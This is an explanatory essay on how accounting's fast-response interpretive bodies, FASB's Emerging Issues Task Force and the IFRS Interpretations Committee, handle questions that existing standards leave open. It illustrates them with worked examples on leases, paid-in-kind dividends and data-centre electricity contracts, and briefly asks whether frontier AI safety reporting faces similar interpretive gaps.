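# Fast-response interpretive bodies in accounting, and whether AI safety reporting needs one

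## Accounting standards and the questions they leave open

A fast-response interpretive body in accounting is a small expert panel that answers narrow questions about how an existing accounting rule applies to a transaction the rule's writers did not foresee. The two best known are the Emerging Issues Task Force (EITF) and the IFRS Interpretations Committee. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the American standard setter, formed the EITF in 1984, and the IFRS committee does similar work for the international rules. Both exist because an accounting standard takes years to write, and companies have to publish accounts in the meantime. Developers of the most advanced AI systems now publish reports on the hazards of their models. The rules for those reports are much newer, and the same difficulty may arise.

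### What a standard does and who sets it

An accounting standard is a rule for reporting one kind of transaction. It specifies what a company records in its accounts, at what amount and in which year, and what it explains in the notes. Some transactions are easy to classify, such as a bank loan, which the borrower reports as a debt. It is much harder to decide whether a shop chain that signs a fifteen-year lease should also report the fixed payments it has promised as a debt.

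The case for common rules rests on investors' limited power to get information. Many shareholders and lenders cannot make a company provide the particular figures they want, so, as FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) puts it, they must rely on general purpose reports, which are written for everybody. They compare these reports to decide where to put their money. If two companies account for the same transaction differently, investors may well mistake a difference in bookkeeping for a difference in the business.

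In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, has legal power over these rules but has mostly not used it. Since 1973 it has relied on FASB, a private body with seven full-time members. In a policy statement, the SEC reaffirmed that it recognises FASB's standards as "generally accepted" for the purposes of securities law (SEC 2003), so companies that file accounts with the SEC must follow them unless it directs otherwise. These rules are called US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles).

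To be recognised under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a standard setter must, among other things, have procedures for promptly considering changes that "emerging accounting issues" make necessary. The SEC added that it expects FASB to deal in good time with issues the SEC's staff refer to it. If FASB cannot resolve an issue within a time the SEC finds acceptable, it should promptly tell the SEC and propose another way to resolve it. The SEC still supervises FASB, and reviewed the fee that funds it for 2025 under the same Act.

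Most other large jurisdictions use IFRS Accounting Standards, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. The IASB is also a private body. It is part of the IFRS Foundation, whose trustees check that the board follows its procedures but have no say over the accounting. In 2007, according to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies in American markets that report under the IASB's rules to reconcile their figures to US GAAP.

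### How a full standard comes about

The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) sets out the steps the IASB currently follows. The first is research, in which the staff collect evidence that existing reporting is deficient and look at possible solutions. For a large project, the board normally publishes a discussion paper at this point and allows at least 120 days for comment. The board then votes in public on whether to take on the project. It considers how important the matter is to investors, what kinds of company it affects and how widely, and whether the benefits are likely to exceed the costs.

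The board must next publish an exposure draft, the full text of the proposed standard, which is normally open for comment for another 120 days. The board then reconsiders its decisions in public meetings, a stage accountants call redeliberation. If it makes fundamental changes that outsiders have had no chance to comment on, it may have to publish a second draft and repeat these steps. A supermajority of the board must approve the final text, and members who vote against it publish their reasons. The text sets an effective date, from which companies must comply.

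FASB follows much the same process, but its formal minimums are lighter. In an accounting podcast, the audit firm PwC described the vote to issue an exposure draft, the staff's summary of the comment letters, a public redeliberation and a final vote on an Accounting Standards Update, the document by which FASB changes US GAAP. Under the 2011 rules, a comprehensive change to a major topic would generally be open for comment for at least 60 days, and a simple majority of the board could pass it.

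FASB originally required a vote of five to two to pass a standard. Its trustees lowered the requirement to four to three in 1977. According to the SEC Historical Society, they restored the five-to-two requirement in 1991 to try to slow down controversial standards. They lowered it again in 2002. The pace of standard setting therefore depends partly on the voting rule that FASB's overseers choose.

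### Where the years go

Leases are the best documented case. Under the old rules, a company could often arrange a lease so that no debt appeared on its balance sheet. *The Leases Project* (Rees and Buchanan, 2016), a review by two of the IASB's technical directors, compared the lease commitments of five failed retail chains with their reported debt. Circuit City, an American electronics retailer, had off-balance-sheet leases worth an estimated $3.3 billion on average in the years before its collapse, against reported debt of $50 million, a ratio of almost 66 to one. The ratio was about 11 to one at Woolworths in Britain and 5.7 to one at the bookseller Borders, the lowest of the five. These cases show how much one rule could leave off a balance sheet, but the people who wrote the new standard picked them, and five failures do not prove that better accounting would have warned anyone.

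The IASB and FASB took on the project jointly in July 2006, according to the IASB's *Due process, re-exposure and permission to draft*. (The board made this decision before the discussion paper, whereas today it would normally decide afterwards.) The table gives Rees and Buchanan's count of the months up to the final standard, IFRS 16, and adds the time before it took effect.

| Period | Ended with | Months | Main work |
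|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 to March 2009 | Discussion paper | 33 | How the lessee, the company renting the asset, should measure a lease |
| March 2009 to August 2010 | First exposure draft | 16 | Adding the accounting of lessors, the owners, as commenters had asked |
| August 2010 to May 2013 | Second exposure draft | 33 | Two models for lessees in place of one, a different lessor model, simpler measurement |
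| May 2013 to January 2016 | IFRS 16 | 31 | Back to one lessee model, lessors left as before, more simplification; ten months of drafting and review |
| January 2016 to January 2019 | Effective date | 36 | Companies prepare |

The standard took nine and a half years to reach a final text, and twelve and a half to become mandatory for companies. Hans Hoogervorst (2016), then the IASB's chair, called the project a "decade-long effort" in a report on the board's recent work.

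The three comment periods took up only about one of the nine and a half years. Each lasted 120 days, according to dates listed by IAS Plus, an accounting news site. The board spent most of the time working out how to measure a lease and then reworking its proposals after each consultation. It received more than 1,700 comment letters and held 15 public round tables and hundreds of other meetings.

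In outline, the board finished where it had started. Its early work assumed one model for lessees and no change for lessors, and IFRS 16 took the same approach nearly seven years after the discussion paper. A sceptic could say the board spent those years going in a circle, and I think that criticism has some merit.

Some of the ten years did go into improving the rule, though, and the measurement requirements got simpler twice. The consultation was also meant to get companies with reason to dislike the rule to follow it, and that took some of the time too. The SEC had warned in 2005 that companies used to designing leases around the accounting guidance would strongly resist any change. According to FASB's rules, people accept a board's conclusions more readily when the board can show that it weighed their comments.

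The last three years were for companies to put the standard into practice. Most respondents thought they needed that long, IAS Plus reported, and every board member agreed to the effective date, which the IFRS Foundation gives as 1 January 2019.

Other large standards had similar waits between being issued and taking effect. The IASB issued its revenue standard, IFRS 15, in 2014, and it took effect in January 2018. The insurance contracts standard, IFRS 17, took even longer. In January 2016 Hoogervorst listed it among the projects the board had yet to finish. The board issued it in 2017, and it replaced a 2004 standard when it took effect in January 2023.

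Boards can move faster on small matters. The IASB may cut the comment period on a narrow and urgent proposal to as little as 30 days if its oversight committee approves, or to less if three quarters of the trustees also consent. It can never drop the comment period altogether. The research, drafting and votes take further time, so a company with a new kind of contract may still have to prepare its year-end accounts before the board has finished.

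### One transaction, two reports

Suppose a rule requires a company to spread the cost of equipment it controls over the equipment's life, and to charge every other cost against profit at once. Its drafters had vans and machines in mind. Two haulage firms then each pay an electricity company £900,000 to install charging posts at their depots. The electricity company owns the posts and may let other vehicles use them at night. Each haulage firm has priority in using the posts at its depot for three years.

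The first haulier decides that it more or less controls the posts, and charges £300,000 a year. The second decides that it does not, and charges the whole £900,000 in the first year. If each would otherwise have earned £1 million a year, the first reports a profit of £700,000 in the first year and the second reports £100,000. The next year the second looks like the better business, with £1 million against £700,000. The contracts and the cash are identical, both readings are honest, and an auditor could defend either. Accountants use the term "diversity in practice" when companies report the same kind of transaction in different ways under the same rule.

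A standard setter can respond by interpreting the rule, which means working out and publishing the answer it already contains. Suppose the standard elsewhere defines control as the power to decide how equipment is used. The electricity company has that power over the posts, so neither haulier controls them and both must expense the full cost immediately.

Suppose instead that the standard does not define control, or defines it in a way that supports either answer. Any answer then requires a new test, perhaps of who uses the posts for most of the day. Adding that test amends the standard, whatever the document is called. The test will also apply to contracts that nobody had in mind when they asked about charging posts, which is the main reason to consult the public first.

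The remaining option, often the right one, is to let companies and their auditors judge the matter themselves. The contract may be rare, the sums small, or the facts so different from one depot to the next that a single answer would be wrong for many of them. Every ruling also adds detail, which can turn a standard built on principles into a list of special cases. The IFRS Foundation asks its boards to balance keeping standards based on principles against adding detail when they respond to new questions.

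Under the IFRS Foundation's tests, a standard-setting project must address a widespread matter on which differences in reporting have, or are likely to have, a material effect. The existing requirements must fail to give companies an adequate basis for an answer. The matter must also be narrow enough to handle efficiently, and the solution must fit within the existing standards. The conditions that existing requirements be inadequate and that the solution fit within existing standards are in tension, since a body that meets both is adding to a rule while staying inside it. FASB's 2011 rules also blur the line between interpreting and amending, because they put an amendment that "changes, interprets, or provides application guidance" in a narrow area into a single class when setting the length of a comment period. The distinction is sound, but on a real question it can be hard to tell whether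 a panel is interpreting or amending.

### Safety reports on AI models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Its developer's safety report describes what the model can do, which hazards the developer looked for, how it tested for them and what safeguards it put in place. Safety reports include the system cards that developers publish alongside their models, and the model reports and transparency reports required under European Union and Californian rules. A lease signed in 2006 was still recognisably a lease in 2019, but developers release new versions of their models within months, and a new version can differ in ways that a reporting rule's authors never considered. Suppose a rule requires hazard tests for every "new model", and two developers each leave a trained network unchanged but let it work unattended for hours and operate other software.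 One might treat the result as a new model, repeat the tests and publish a full report, while the other might only add a paragraph to its old report. A reader comparing the two reports could not tell whether the second system was safer or its developer had read the rule differently.

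## How FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force decides a question

Soon after FASB opened in 1973, it found that two people could honestly read the same standard differently. Every new standard left some questions open, and new tax laws and new kinds of deals raised more. In *Some Reflections on Standards Setting*, Ball (1989) reports that such questions took up as much as a third of the staff's time. Ball was an assistant director at FASB and plainly admired the task force, so the paper's account of its early years is favorable, though detailed.

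In 1982 the Financial Accounting Foundation, FASB's parent organisation, said in a review that the board should give more timely guidance. The foundation did not make clear whether it wanted faster answers or more of them, and other critics were already complaining of "standards overload". FASB asked a group of seven senior people, chaired by a finance executive from Shell Oil, to find out whether there was a problem. The group held a public hearing, took evidence from the SEC's chief accountant and concluded that FASB was mostly doing a good job.

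They still recommended two changes. FASB's staff should cover more questions in their Technical Bulletins, written under the board's oversight. FASB should also set up a group of auditors and company accountants to spot new problems and solve them if possible, or otherwise warn the board that it had to act. Ball thought the board was too far from daily practice to see such problems coming, and its procedures were too slow for the deals in question. An investment banker had told the staff that many proposed transactions had a "shelf life" of about three months.

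### The 1984 design

FASB appointed the task force's fifteen part-time members in the summer of 1984, and they first met that July. Eleven were senior technical partners of audit firms, eight from the country's largest firms and three from smaller ones. The other four came from associations of company executives and accountants. FASB wanted people who would hear of a new kind of transaction before any company had reported it, and so before diversity in practice set in. FASB's director of research chaired the meetings, and the SEC's chief accountant and a representative of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the auditors' professional body, also took part. None of these three voted.

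No member represented investors, the people who read the reports, even though Ball wrote that the panel brought together all the major "players" in financial reporting.

Using part-timers also partly revived an arrangement that FASB had replaced. The members of its predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board, were senior partners and executives with other full-time jobs. Critics said they worked too slowly and that an audit partner might vote as a major client wished. Ball thought the second criticism mostly unfair, because clients disagreed with each other and some partners defended methods they had forced on unwilling clients. His argument is weaker for a new and narrow kind of deal, because the few companies using it may all want the same answer.

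The task force met about every six weeks, usually for one day, and discussed six or more issues each time. By September 1989 it had considered 200 issues. It had reached a consensus, its term for an agreed answer, on 131 of them and failed to agree on 25. FASB, the SEC or a committee of the auditors' institute had dealt with some of the other 44, and the rest were still open. The 200 issues amount to about 40 new ones a year. *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year* (Lugo, 2023) gives a range of 30 to 40 for some of the early years. The task force chose its own questions in that period, and its decisions took effect right after its meetings, so outsiders had little chance to object to an answer before companies had to deal with it.

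As of September 1989, FASB had issued 38 formal Interpretations, but none since 1984. The timing suggests that the task force had taken over much of that work.

Ball admitted that the panel, though good at emerging problems, was "not so good on emerged problems", meaning old ones that had long gone unrecognised. One likely reason is that each firm by then had years of published accounts to defend. If so, a panel of this kind does its best work early, when its members have the least experience of the transaction.

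### Why companies followed its answers

The task force had no power to issue or enforce a standard. Granatowski's master's thesis, *The Emerging Issues Task Force of the Financial Accounting Standards Board* (1988), looked at why its answers were still influential. Granatowski read the task force's public records and interviewed its representatives and FASB staff.

The task force's membership was part of the explanation. Members took each consensus back to their firms, where it became or confirmed the policy the firm applied to its clients. A company that disliked an answer could not easily avoid it by moving to another large auditor, because all eight of the largest were on the panel. Granatowski called it "safe to assume" that firms adopted the answers. She was probably right, but she did not count how many did.

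The SEC gave companies a stronger reason to follow a consensus. Its staff expressed support for the task force in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 57, and its chief accountant attended every meeting. The SEC also made it clear that it might challenge any listed company whose accounting departed from a consensus, so for listed companies the formally voluntary answers were effectively mandatory.

Private companies did not face that pressure, and Granatowski found that parts of the profession barely knew the task force existed. FASB's caution about publishing the task force's work probably contributed. Ball recalled that the board was reluctant to let the task force issue pronouncements, so at first it sold the issue papers and minutes, singly or by subscription. It collected summaries in a loose-leaf service called *EITF Abstracts* only after repeated requests. Until then, companies had to look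 in the task force's minutes for rules that the SEC might hold them to.

By supporting the panel, the SEC also gained influence over its answers. By 2012, according to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC could speak at meetings and advise the panel's Agenda Committee when it believed that only one answer was acceptable. SEC staff also used the meetings to announce their own views, sometimes on matters unrelated to the panel's questions. One of these announcements, on how to classify shares that a company may have to buy back, first appeared under the panel's name as "EITF Topic D-98", although the panel never voted on the text as an answer of its own. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Measurement of Paid-in-Kind Dividends on Equity-Classified Preferred Stock* (2026) notes that it is still part of US GAAP.

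### From consensus to recommendation

FASB later took much of this freedom away. By 2012 the board had to approve, or ratify, a consensus. The panel reached a consensus if no more than three members objected. It had 13 members that year, so at least ten had to accept an answer, though not all of them had to favor it.

The Codification of 2009 changed the form of the answers too. FASB spent five years merging thousands of separate accounting standards for companies and other non-governmental bodies into a single authoritative text, arranged under roughly 90 topics. Accounting literature outside that text lost its authority, so a consensus now had to become an Accounting Standards Update (ASU) to be binding. In 2015, for example, the panel answered a question about electricity contracts in certain regional power markets. FASB published the answer as ASU 2015-13, with "a consensus of the Emerging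 Issues Task Force" in the title, as the Journal of Accountancy (2015) reported.

By 2023, Lugo reported, the task force had twelve members and could work only on projects that FASB assigned to it. FASB therefore decided which questions the task force took up, as well as whether its answers stood.

Some respondents to a 2021 FASB consultation wanted the task force to have the weight and speed of the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which sets its own agenda. FASB's chair, Richard Jones, announced a compromise in December 2023. The task force would regain control of its agenda, but its output would "simply be a recommendation to the FASB", made as a project request with a proposed solution. IAS Plus dates the new operating procedures to March 2024.

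Bramwell (2024) reported in *FASB Selects 11 Professionals to Sit on Emerging Issues Task Force* that under these procedures outsiders can send questions straight to the task force, which makes recommendations by majority vote. Six of the eleven members can therefore pass a recommendation that the other five oppose, whereas under the older rule four objections were enough to stop an answer. The lower threshold is easier to accept now that the board votes on everything afterwards.

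FASB also changed the membership. Of the eleven people it named in April 2024, five were chief accountants of audit firms. Three worked for companies that publish accounts (the software company ServiceNow, the bank Citigroup and the utility American Electric Power). The other three came from Moody's, R.G. Associates and Schilit Forensics, which analyse companies' accounts for investors and lenders. Auditors, who had held eleven of the fifteen seats in 1984, no longer had a majority. At least one of their seats appears to belong to whoever is the firm's chief accountant. KPMG's chief accountant was on the 2024 list, and *FASB Appoints New Member to its Emerging Issues Task Force* (O'Bannon, 2025) reported that FASB's chair appointed the firm's new chief accountant the following year.

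Lugo judged that the plan would give the panel almost the same standing as the IFRS committee. That seems right about the choice of questions, but the panel's answers have become less binding. They first took effect after a meeting, then needed FASB's ratification, and are now suggestions that FASB may decline to take up.

### The current procedure, followed through one case

A question about preferred shares shows what each step involves. Holders of preferred shares receive dividends before common shareholders do. The shares usually carry a liquidation preference, the amount the company owes the holder if it closes down or is sold. Some companies pay the dividends by issuing more preferred shares or raising the liquidation preference of existing ones, which accountants call payment in kind.

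When a company pays a preferred dividend without using cash, it has to decide what amount to record. The choice affects earnings per share because the company subtracts preferred dividends from its profit before dividing the rest among the common shares. US GAAP had no rule for measuring these dividends, and companies were using different methods.

The Agenda Committee added the question to the task force's agenda on 9 January 2025, according to Deloitte's *Summary of the March Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2025). Once a question is on the agenda, a lead member drafts the issue summary, which describes the transaction, limits the scope of the question and lists possible answers. Deloitte was the lead member for this question, so its summary of the meeting describes options the firm had drafted.

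The issue summary kept the question narrow. It left out preferred shares that a company classifies as debt and dividends payable in a different kind of share. It also left out promises of a fixed value, such as $1,000 worth of shares, where the contract already supplies the amount. The panel then had three alternatives to consider:

- **Alternative A:** measure the dividend at fair value, meaning what the new preferred shares are worth on the day the company records it.
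- **Alternative B:** multiply the dividend rate stated in the share agreement by the liquidation preference.
- **Alternative C:** let the method depend on whether the payment in kind is discretionary, that is, whether the company or the holder could have chosen cash.

In Deloitte's example of the stated-rate method, a company issues one million convertible preferred shares at $10 each, with a liquidation preference of $10 and a dividend of 6 per cent a year. For the first quarter it owes $150,000 (1.5 per cent of $10 million), which it pays with 15,000 new shares.

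To see what the fair-value method would have done, suppose each preferred share is now worth $14 because holders can convert it into common shares that have risen in price. Suppose also the company earned $1 million in the quarter and has 500,000 common shares.

| | Fair value (rejected) | Stated rate (adopted) |
|---|---|---|
| New preferred shares | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Amount recorded for each | $14 | $10 |
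| Dividend | $210,000 | $150,000 |
| Profit left for common shareholders | $790,000 | $850,000 |
| Earnings per common share | $1.58 | $1.70 |

The company has issued the same shares and earned the same profit in both columns. If the preferred shares had fallen to $7, the fair-value dividend would have been only $105,000 and earnings per share $1.79. A company using fair value would therefore have reported lower earnings for its common shareholders as its preferred shares rose in price, even if its business had not changed.

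Fair value is a reasonable choice because the holders received shares worth $210,000 and the common shareholders gave up that much of the company. The argument against it is that the agreement entitles the holders to 1.5 per cent of $10 a share, much as a loan agreement may add unpaid interest to the debt. A company can also read the rate from the agreement, whereas it would need a valuation for preferred shares that nobody trades.

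On 25 March 2025 the panel voted 9 to 1 for the stated rate. Members agreed unanimously that the change should apply to all entities for future dividends. They split 5 to 5 on whether companies should also be able to apply it to past dividends, though every member would accept either outcome. The tie mattered little because the panel was only making a recommendation, and FASB's staff took on the question for further research.

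The staff then writes a memo to the board that includes the panel's materials, a summary of its discussion, the basis for its recommendation and an analysis of whether the question meets FASB's criteria for a project. At one public meeting, FASB expects to decide whether to add the project, vote on each substantive point, weigh costs against benefits and tell the staff to draft an Accounting Standards Update (ASU). Board members then approve the ASU by written ballot.

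FASB added the dividend project in April 2025. It published the exposure draft on 30 September and took comments for 27 days, until 27 October, according to Deloitte's *FASB Proposes Guidance on Measurement of Paid-in-Kind Dividends on Equity-Classified Preferred Stock* (2025). After redeliberation, the board issued the final rule, ASU 2026-01, on 23 April 2026. Companies must apply it for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026 and may adopt it earlier.

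The board kept the panel's answer. *New ASU Clarifies Measurement of Paid-in-Kind Dividends* (Schaeffer and Friedman, 2026) explains that the board considered the stated rate more objective and cheaper to apply than fair value. The board also thought the method gave readers some information about the size of the preferred shareholders' claim.

The rule also removed the discretion test that Alternative C depended on. In another of Deloitte's examples, the dividend rate is 6 per cent if the company pays in cash and 8 per cent if it pays in kind. Before the ASU, a company would commonly have chosen its method according to whether such a dividend was discretionary. Now it applies the 8 per cent rate and records $200,000 for the quarter.

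FASB let companies choose on the point that had divided the panel. They can apply the rule only to new dividends, or they can also restate earlier periods for preferred shares that are still outstanding. Ball had warned in 1989 that such choices confuse analysts, who have to work out which option each company chose. The choice creates a new difference in reporting, though it is temporary and smaller than the one the project was meant to end. The ASU also doesn't specify when a company should record the dividend, so two companies may still report the same kind of payment in different quarters.

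The standard did not answer the question, so FASB amended it by adding a paragraph to the Codification. Under the 2024 procedure, every answer that changes the Codification goes through the same steps, including a public comment period, so the task force does not have to decide whether it is interpreting a standard or amending it. This protects against a small group changing a rule without public comment, but it also means the task force can no longer just tell companies what an existing rule means, even when the answer is fairly clear.

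### A panel that can leave things out

The panel showed similar restraint on a question about mortgages. A bank that sells a home loan often keeps the right to collect the borrower's payments in return for a fee. If the borrower refinances, the old loan ends, but the bank may win the new one, which the industry calls recapture. Buyers of these collection rights pay extra for the chance of recapture. Companies disagreed about whether the value of the right should include that chance.

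The task force voted 9 to 1 on 12 March 2026 to treat the two as a single asset, according to Deloitte's *Summary of the March Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026). It had also considered keeping them separate, as well as a mixed treatment that would have counted recapture in rights a company bought but not in rights it kept after selling its own loans. The mixed treatment followed the general accounting rule against recording intangible assets a company creates itself, but it would have given otherwise similar rights different values depending on how the company came to hold them.

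Members then agreed unanimously not to define recapture, extend the answer beyond home loans, change how companies write off the asset over time or ask for more disclosure. Each of these would have taken the answer beyond the question. FASB added the project to its own agenda on 27 May, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 27 Meeting* (2026).

### Electricity contracts for data centres

In December 2025, the Agenda Committee took on a question involving much larger sums. Operators of very large data centres now sign contracts to buy electricity for up to 20 years. These contracts usually require them to buy a minimum amount, so that the supplier can recover the cost of building power plants and lines.

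Many of these contracts meet the accounting definition of a derivative, a contract whose value moves with the price of something else. A company must normally revalue a derivative at each reporting date and include the change in its profit. An exception for "normal purchases and normal sales" covers goods that the company will receive or deliver in the course of its business. To use it, the company must show that physical delivery is probable throughout the contract. Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026) explains that this is difficult here because a regulator may refuse approval, construction may run late, or the data centre may need less power than its owner expected. In any of these cases, the buyer may settle part of the contract in money instead of taking the electricity, which accountants call net settlement.

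In a hypothetical example, a company agrees to buy one million megawatt-hours of electricity a year for 20 years at $60 each. If the market price for the whole period then falls to $50, the contract loses $10 in value on each of the 20 million megawatt-hours. Under derivative accounting, the company would immediately report a loss of $200 million, before discounting, even if it planned to use all the electricity in its own buildings. Under the exception, it would report the cost of the electricity as it used it.

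The panel discussed the matter in a closed education session in March 2026 and deliberated on it on 23 June. It had several routes to consider:

- Create a new exception for these contracts.
- Extend an existing exception for electricity capacity to include retail buyers.
- Set a percentage of the contract that the parties must settle physically.
- Split each contract, treating the part that the company will probably settle in money as a derivative and the rest as an ordinary purchase.

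Splitting the contract follows the economics most closely, since a company that resells a third of its electricity is exposed to the market price on that third. But it would require the company to estimate in advance how much it will resell, and to keep two sets of accounts for one contract. The panel preferred to refine the existing exception with a percentage, but did not settle on the number and sent FASB two versions. One required physical settlement of 90 per cent of the contract quantities but permitted certain kinds of net settlement, and the other required 70 per cent.

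Suppose the data centre in the example opens late and takes 400,000 megawatt-hours in each of the first two years and 850,000 in each of the remaining 18. It will have used 16.1 million of the 20 million megawatt-hours, or 80.5 per cent. The contract passes with a 70 per cent threshold and fails with a 90 per cent threshold, unless the early shortfall is of a permitted kind. A company with that contract would report the $200 million loss under one version and not the other.

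Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 5 Meeting* (2026) reports that FASB decided on 5 August 2026 to add the project and tentatively chose a threshold of 70 per cent. Companies would test the threshold by a cumulative method. If that means adding up deliveries over the life of the contract, as seems likely, the two poor years at the start would not disqualify the contract. Companies using the new test would also have to disclose more every year.

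The 70 per cent test is a bright line, a numerical test that requires no judgement except about how much electricity the company is likely to use. It would spare many buyers from reporting large gains and losses on power they intend to consume. It would also let a company settle up to 30 per cent of a contract in money and keep that part out of derivative accounting. In the example, that part is 3.9 million megawatt-hours, so a $10 fall in the price per megawatt-hour would cost the company $39 million on it. The extra disclosures may tell investors about some of this exposure, but the loss would not appear in profit until later.

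A fixed percentage also gives people who write contracts a threshold to draft around, as the old lease rules did. A buyer whose forecast comes to 68 per cent will have a strong reason to reconsider the forecast or the contract. The panel members named in 2024 included the chief accounting officer of an electricity company, who knows from experience how these contracts work but whose employer has an interest in how companies account for them. Such conflicts of interest are a long-standing worry about part-time members, and one reason to have a full-time board make the final decision in public.

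The August decisions do not yet bind anyone. FASB told its staff to draft a proposed ASU, which must still go through public comment. Until the decisions take effect, a company that signs one of these contracts has to use the existing test and show that physical delivery is probable throughout the term, including any years when its data centre is still under construction.

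## How the IFRS Interpretations Committee answers a question or declines it

Since 2024, FASB's task force has been unable to tell companies what an existing standard means without proposing an amendment. The IFRS Interpretations Committee does so several times a year, in a document that formally records a decision not to change anything. When the committee concludes that a question does not call for new rules, it publishes its reasons as an agenda decision. If the standard already contains the answer, the agenda decision usually explains it, and companies in the same position have to account for the transaction that way. The committee can also write a formal IFRIC Interpretation, which becomes part of the standards. (IFRIC comes from the committee's former name.)

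### Who sits on the committee and who can ask

The IFRS Foundation's trustees appoint the Committee's 14 voting members, who serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to be independent, according to the Foundation's staff paper *Due Process Handbook Proposed Revisions* (2024). Under the Foundation's Handbook, members may not vote on behalf of a firm or other organisation, or send a proxy, and ten members make a quorum. Their meetings are public and webcast live. Staff papers normally go out at least ten days beforehand, and nearly all are public. Some IASB members attend, and regulators can observe.

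The Foundation's staff consider it a strength that members apply the standards in their daily work. Brian O'Donovan was KPMG's global leader for IFRS reporting while he sat on the committee. The committee's answers may affect such a member's clients, which was also the old objection to part-time members in the United States. Outsiders can hear a member's arguments at the public meetings, but they can't tell what influenced those arguments.

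Anyone with an interest in the accounts may submit a question. Most questions arrive as formal submissions, though the staff have sometimes written up less formal ones, including an investor's question about disclosure. During a 2019 review of the procedures, one audit firm asked the committee to accept only formal submissions from outside. The staff refused because such a rule would in practice exclude investors. PwC wanted the staff to screen out questions that had only one supportable answer or that only an amendment could resolve, and to publish a list of those they removed. The staff thought this might be worth considering later, but the committee had no backlog at the time.

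Investors have the right to take part but seldom do. When the IFRS Foundation consulted on its latest Handbook, it received 39 letters. By the Foundation's count, 36 per cent came from accountants and auditors, 31 per cent from standard setters, and 5 per cent, or about two letters, from investors. The subject was procedure, which may interest investors less than a ruling on a company they own. Still, the Handbook acknowledges that investors can be under-represented among people who write comment letters. It tells the two boards to seek out investors through surveys and meetings, but does not require the committee to do the same.

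### When a question justifies a new rule

The current Handbook dates from April 2026 and replaced the August 2020 version. The German standard setter DRSC (2026) reported that the trustees published it on 30 April and that it contained no fundamental changes.

The most useful change for the committee was a definition of "widespread effect", which a question has always needed to justify a change in the rules. People who submitted questions had complained that they did not know what the term meant. The IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026) now requires that the transaction be prevalent, or likely to become so, and that companies be accounting for it in different ways, or be likely to, with a material effect on the people concerned.

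The staff first proposed to require evidence of widespread diversity in how companies account for a transaction. Respondents asked the Foundation to count expected diversity as well, and it agreed. The committee can therefore act on a new kind of contract before companies have published conflicting accounts, as FASB hoped in 1984 that its own task force would do.

The committee was asked over what period an educational institution should report tuition fees as revenue when students attend for about ten months and then have a summer break. In 2025, it declined to start a project because the matter did not have widespread effect, according to HM Treasury's *IFRS Interpretations Committee update* (2025).

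Such a difference can matter little. Suppose a school charges £12,000 for a year that begins in September. If it spreads the fee over ten months of teaching, it reports £1,200 a month, or £7,200 for January to June. If it spreads the fee over twelve months, it reports £1,000 a month, or £6,000 for the same half-year. Both methods give £12,000 over a full calendar year if fees and student numbers stay the same. The choice would matter for half-yearly figures and for a school that was growing quickly.

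One national standard setter thought the committee should also take questions that matter a great deal to a few companies. The Foundation's staff replied that this would make the committee a technical helpdesk for everyone who uses the standards. The staff described the risk fairly, but declining these questions leaves the companies and their auditors to settle them on their own.

The other tests, described earlier, are that the existing standards give no adequate answer and that a narrow solution fits within them. A question can also be too narrow to justify a public consultation. If a question passes every test, a simple majority of the members present decides whether to write an Interpretation or recommend that the IASB amend the standard. If it fails any of them, the committee explains why in an agenda decision.

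An agenda decision does not always contain an answer. The committee may have found that companies already agree, or that a new rule would help one company while raising doubts for others with slightly different contracts. It may also have found the question too broad to resolve without a full project.

### Two routes with different votes

To make an Interpretation, the committee writes a draft at its public meetings, deriving the answer from the principles in the relevant standards. The answer must not change those standards or conflict with them. If no more than four members object, the draft goes to the IASB, where four objections stop its release. After the public comments, the committee reconsiders the text, decides whether the changes are large enough to need another consultation, and votes again.

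The IASB then votes on the answer in public. It can edit the wording or move the effective date, but it cannot replace the answer with its own at that stage. If it rejects the answer, it gives its reasons and may send the matter back. The published Interpretation includes the reasons of any IASB member who dissented, but not the objections of committee members, which appear only in the staff paper for the board.

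An agenda decision follows a shorter process. The committee publishes a tentative version in *IFRIC Update*, its meeting summary, and invites comments. In the latest round, the HKICPA's *Exposure Draft 2026* (2026), a consultation page of the Hong Kong accountants' institute, lists a 30 November comment deadline for tentative decisions the institute circulated on 30 September. The committee then confirms its decision, revises it or reconsiders whether the rules need to change. If it confirms the decision, IASB members can object on the grounds that the matter does need a new rule or that the explanation adds to the existing rules.

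| | IFRIC Interpretation | Agenda decision |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | No more than four of the 14 members object | Simple majority of members present |
| Comment period | At least 90 days; at least 30 if narrow and urgent, with the oversight committee's approval | Normally 60 days |
| IASB's part | Supermajority in favour: nine votes on a board of 14 | Four objections stop publication |
| Effect on the standards | Becomes part of them | Cannot add or change a requirement |
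| Start date | Set in the Interpretation | None |

The committee can add an answer to the standards by issuing an Interpretation, which at least ten of its 14 members must accept. It needs only a majority of the members present to issue an agenda decision declaring that the standards already contain the answer. That means eight votes if all 14 attend, and six if only ten do.

The IASB's voting rules partly make up for this, because four of the board's 14 members can stop an agenda decision, while a finished Interpretation can pass with five members against it. But an Interpretation needs nine votes in favour, whereas an agenda decision goes ahead if members say nothing.

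The committee now uses agenda decisions far more than formal Interpretations. It published 13 agenda decisions with explanations in 2016, 11 in 2017 and nine in 2018, according to an IFRS Foundation paper of January 2019. The IFRS Foundation's *Compilation of Agenda Decisions Volume 14 published* (2026) lists eight new ones for the six months to April 2026 and updates to six older ones. People the Foundation consulted before its 2024 paper remarked on how little the committee had used formal Interpretations in recent years, and thought unclear guidance on when to use them might be part of the reason. The lower voting threshold and shorter consultation for agenda decisions probably matter too.

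Under the Handbook, the committee should give answers that last for a reasonable time, and it does not act as an "urgent issues group" when it writes Interpretations. It normally does not take up a topic that a forthcoming standard will deal with.

### How a refusal came to bind companies

The committee used to decline questions in agenda decisions that did not explain how the standards applied, and people complained. In 2012 it began to add explanations, and respondents to a 2015 review by the trustees supported the practice. The explanations gave companies detailed answers, but it was unclear how much authority those answers had.

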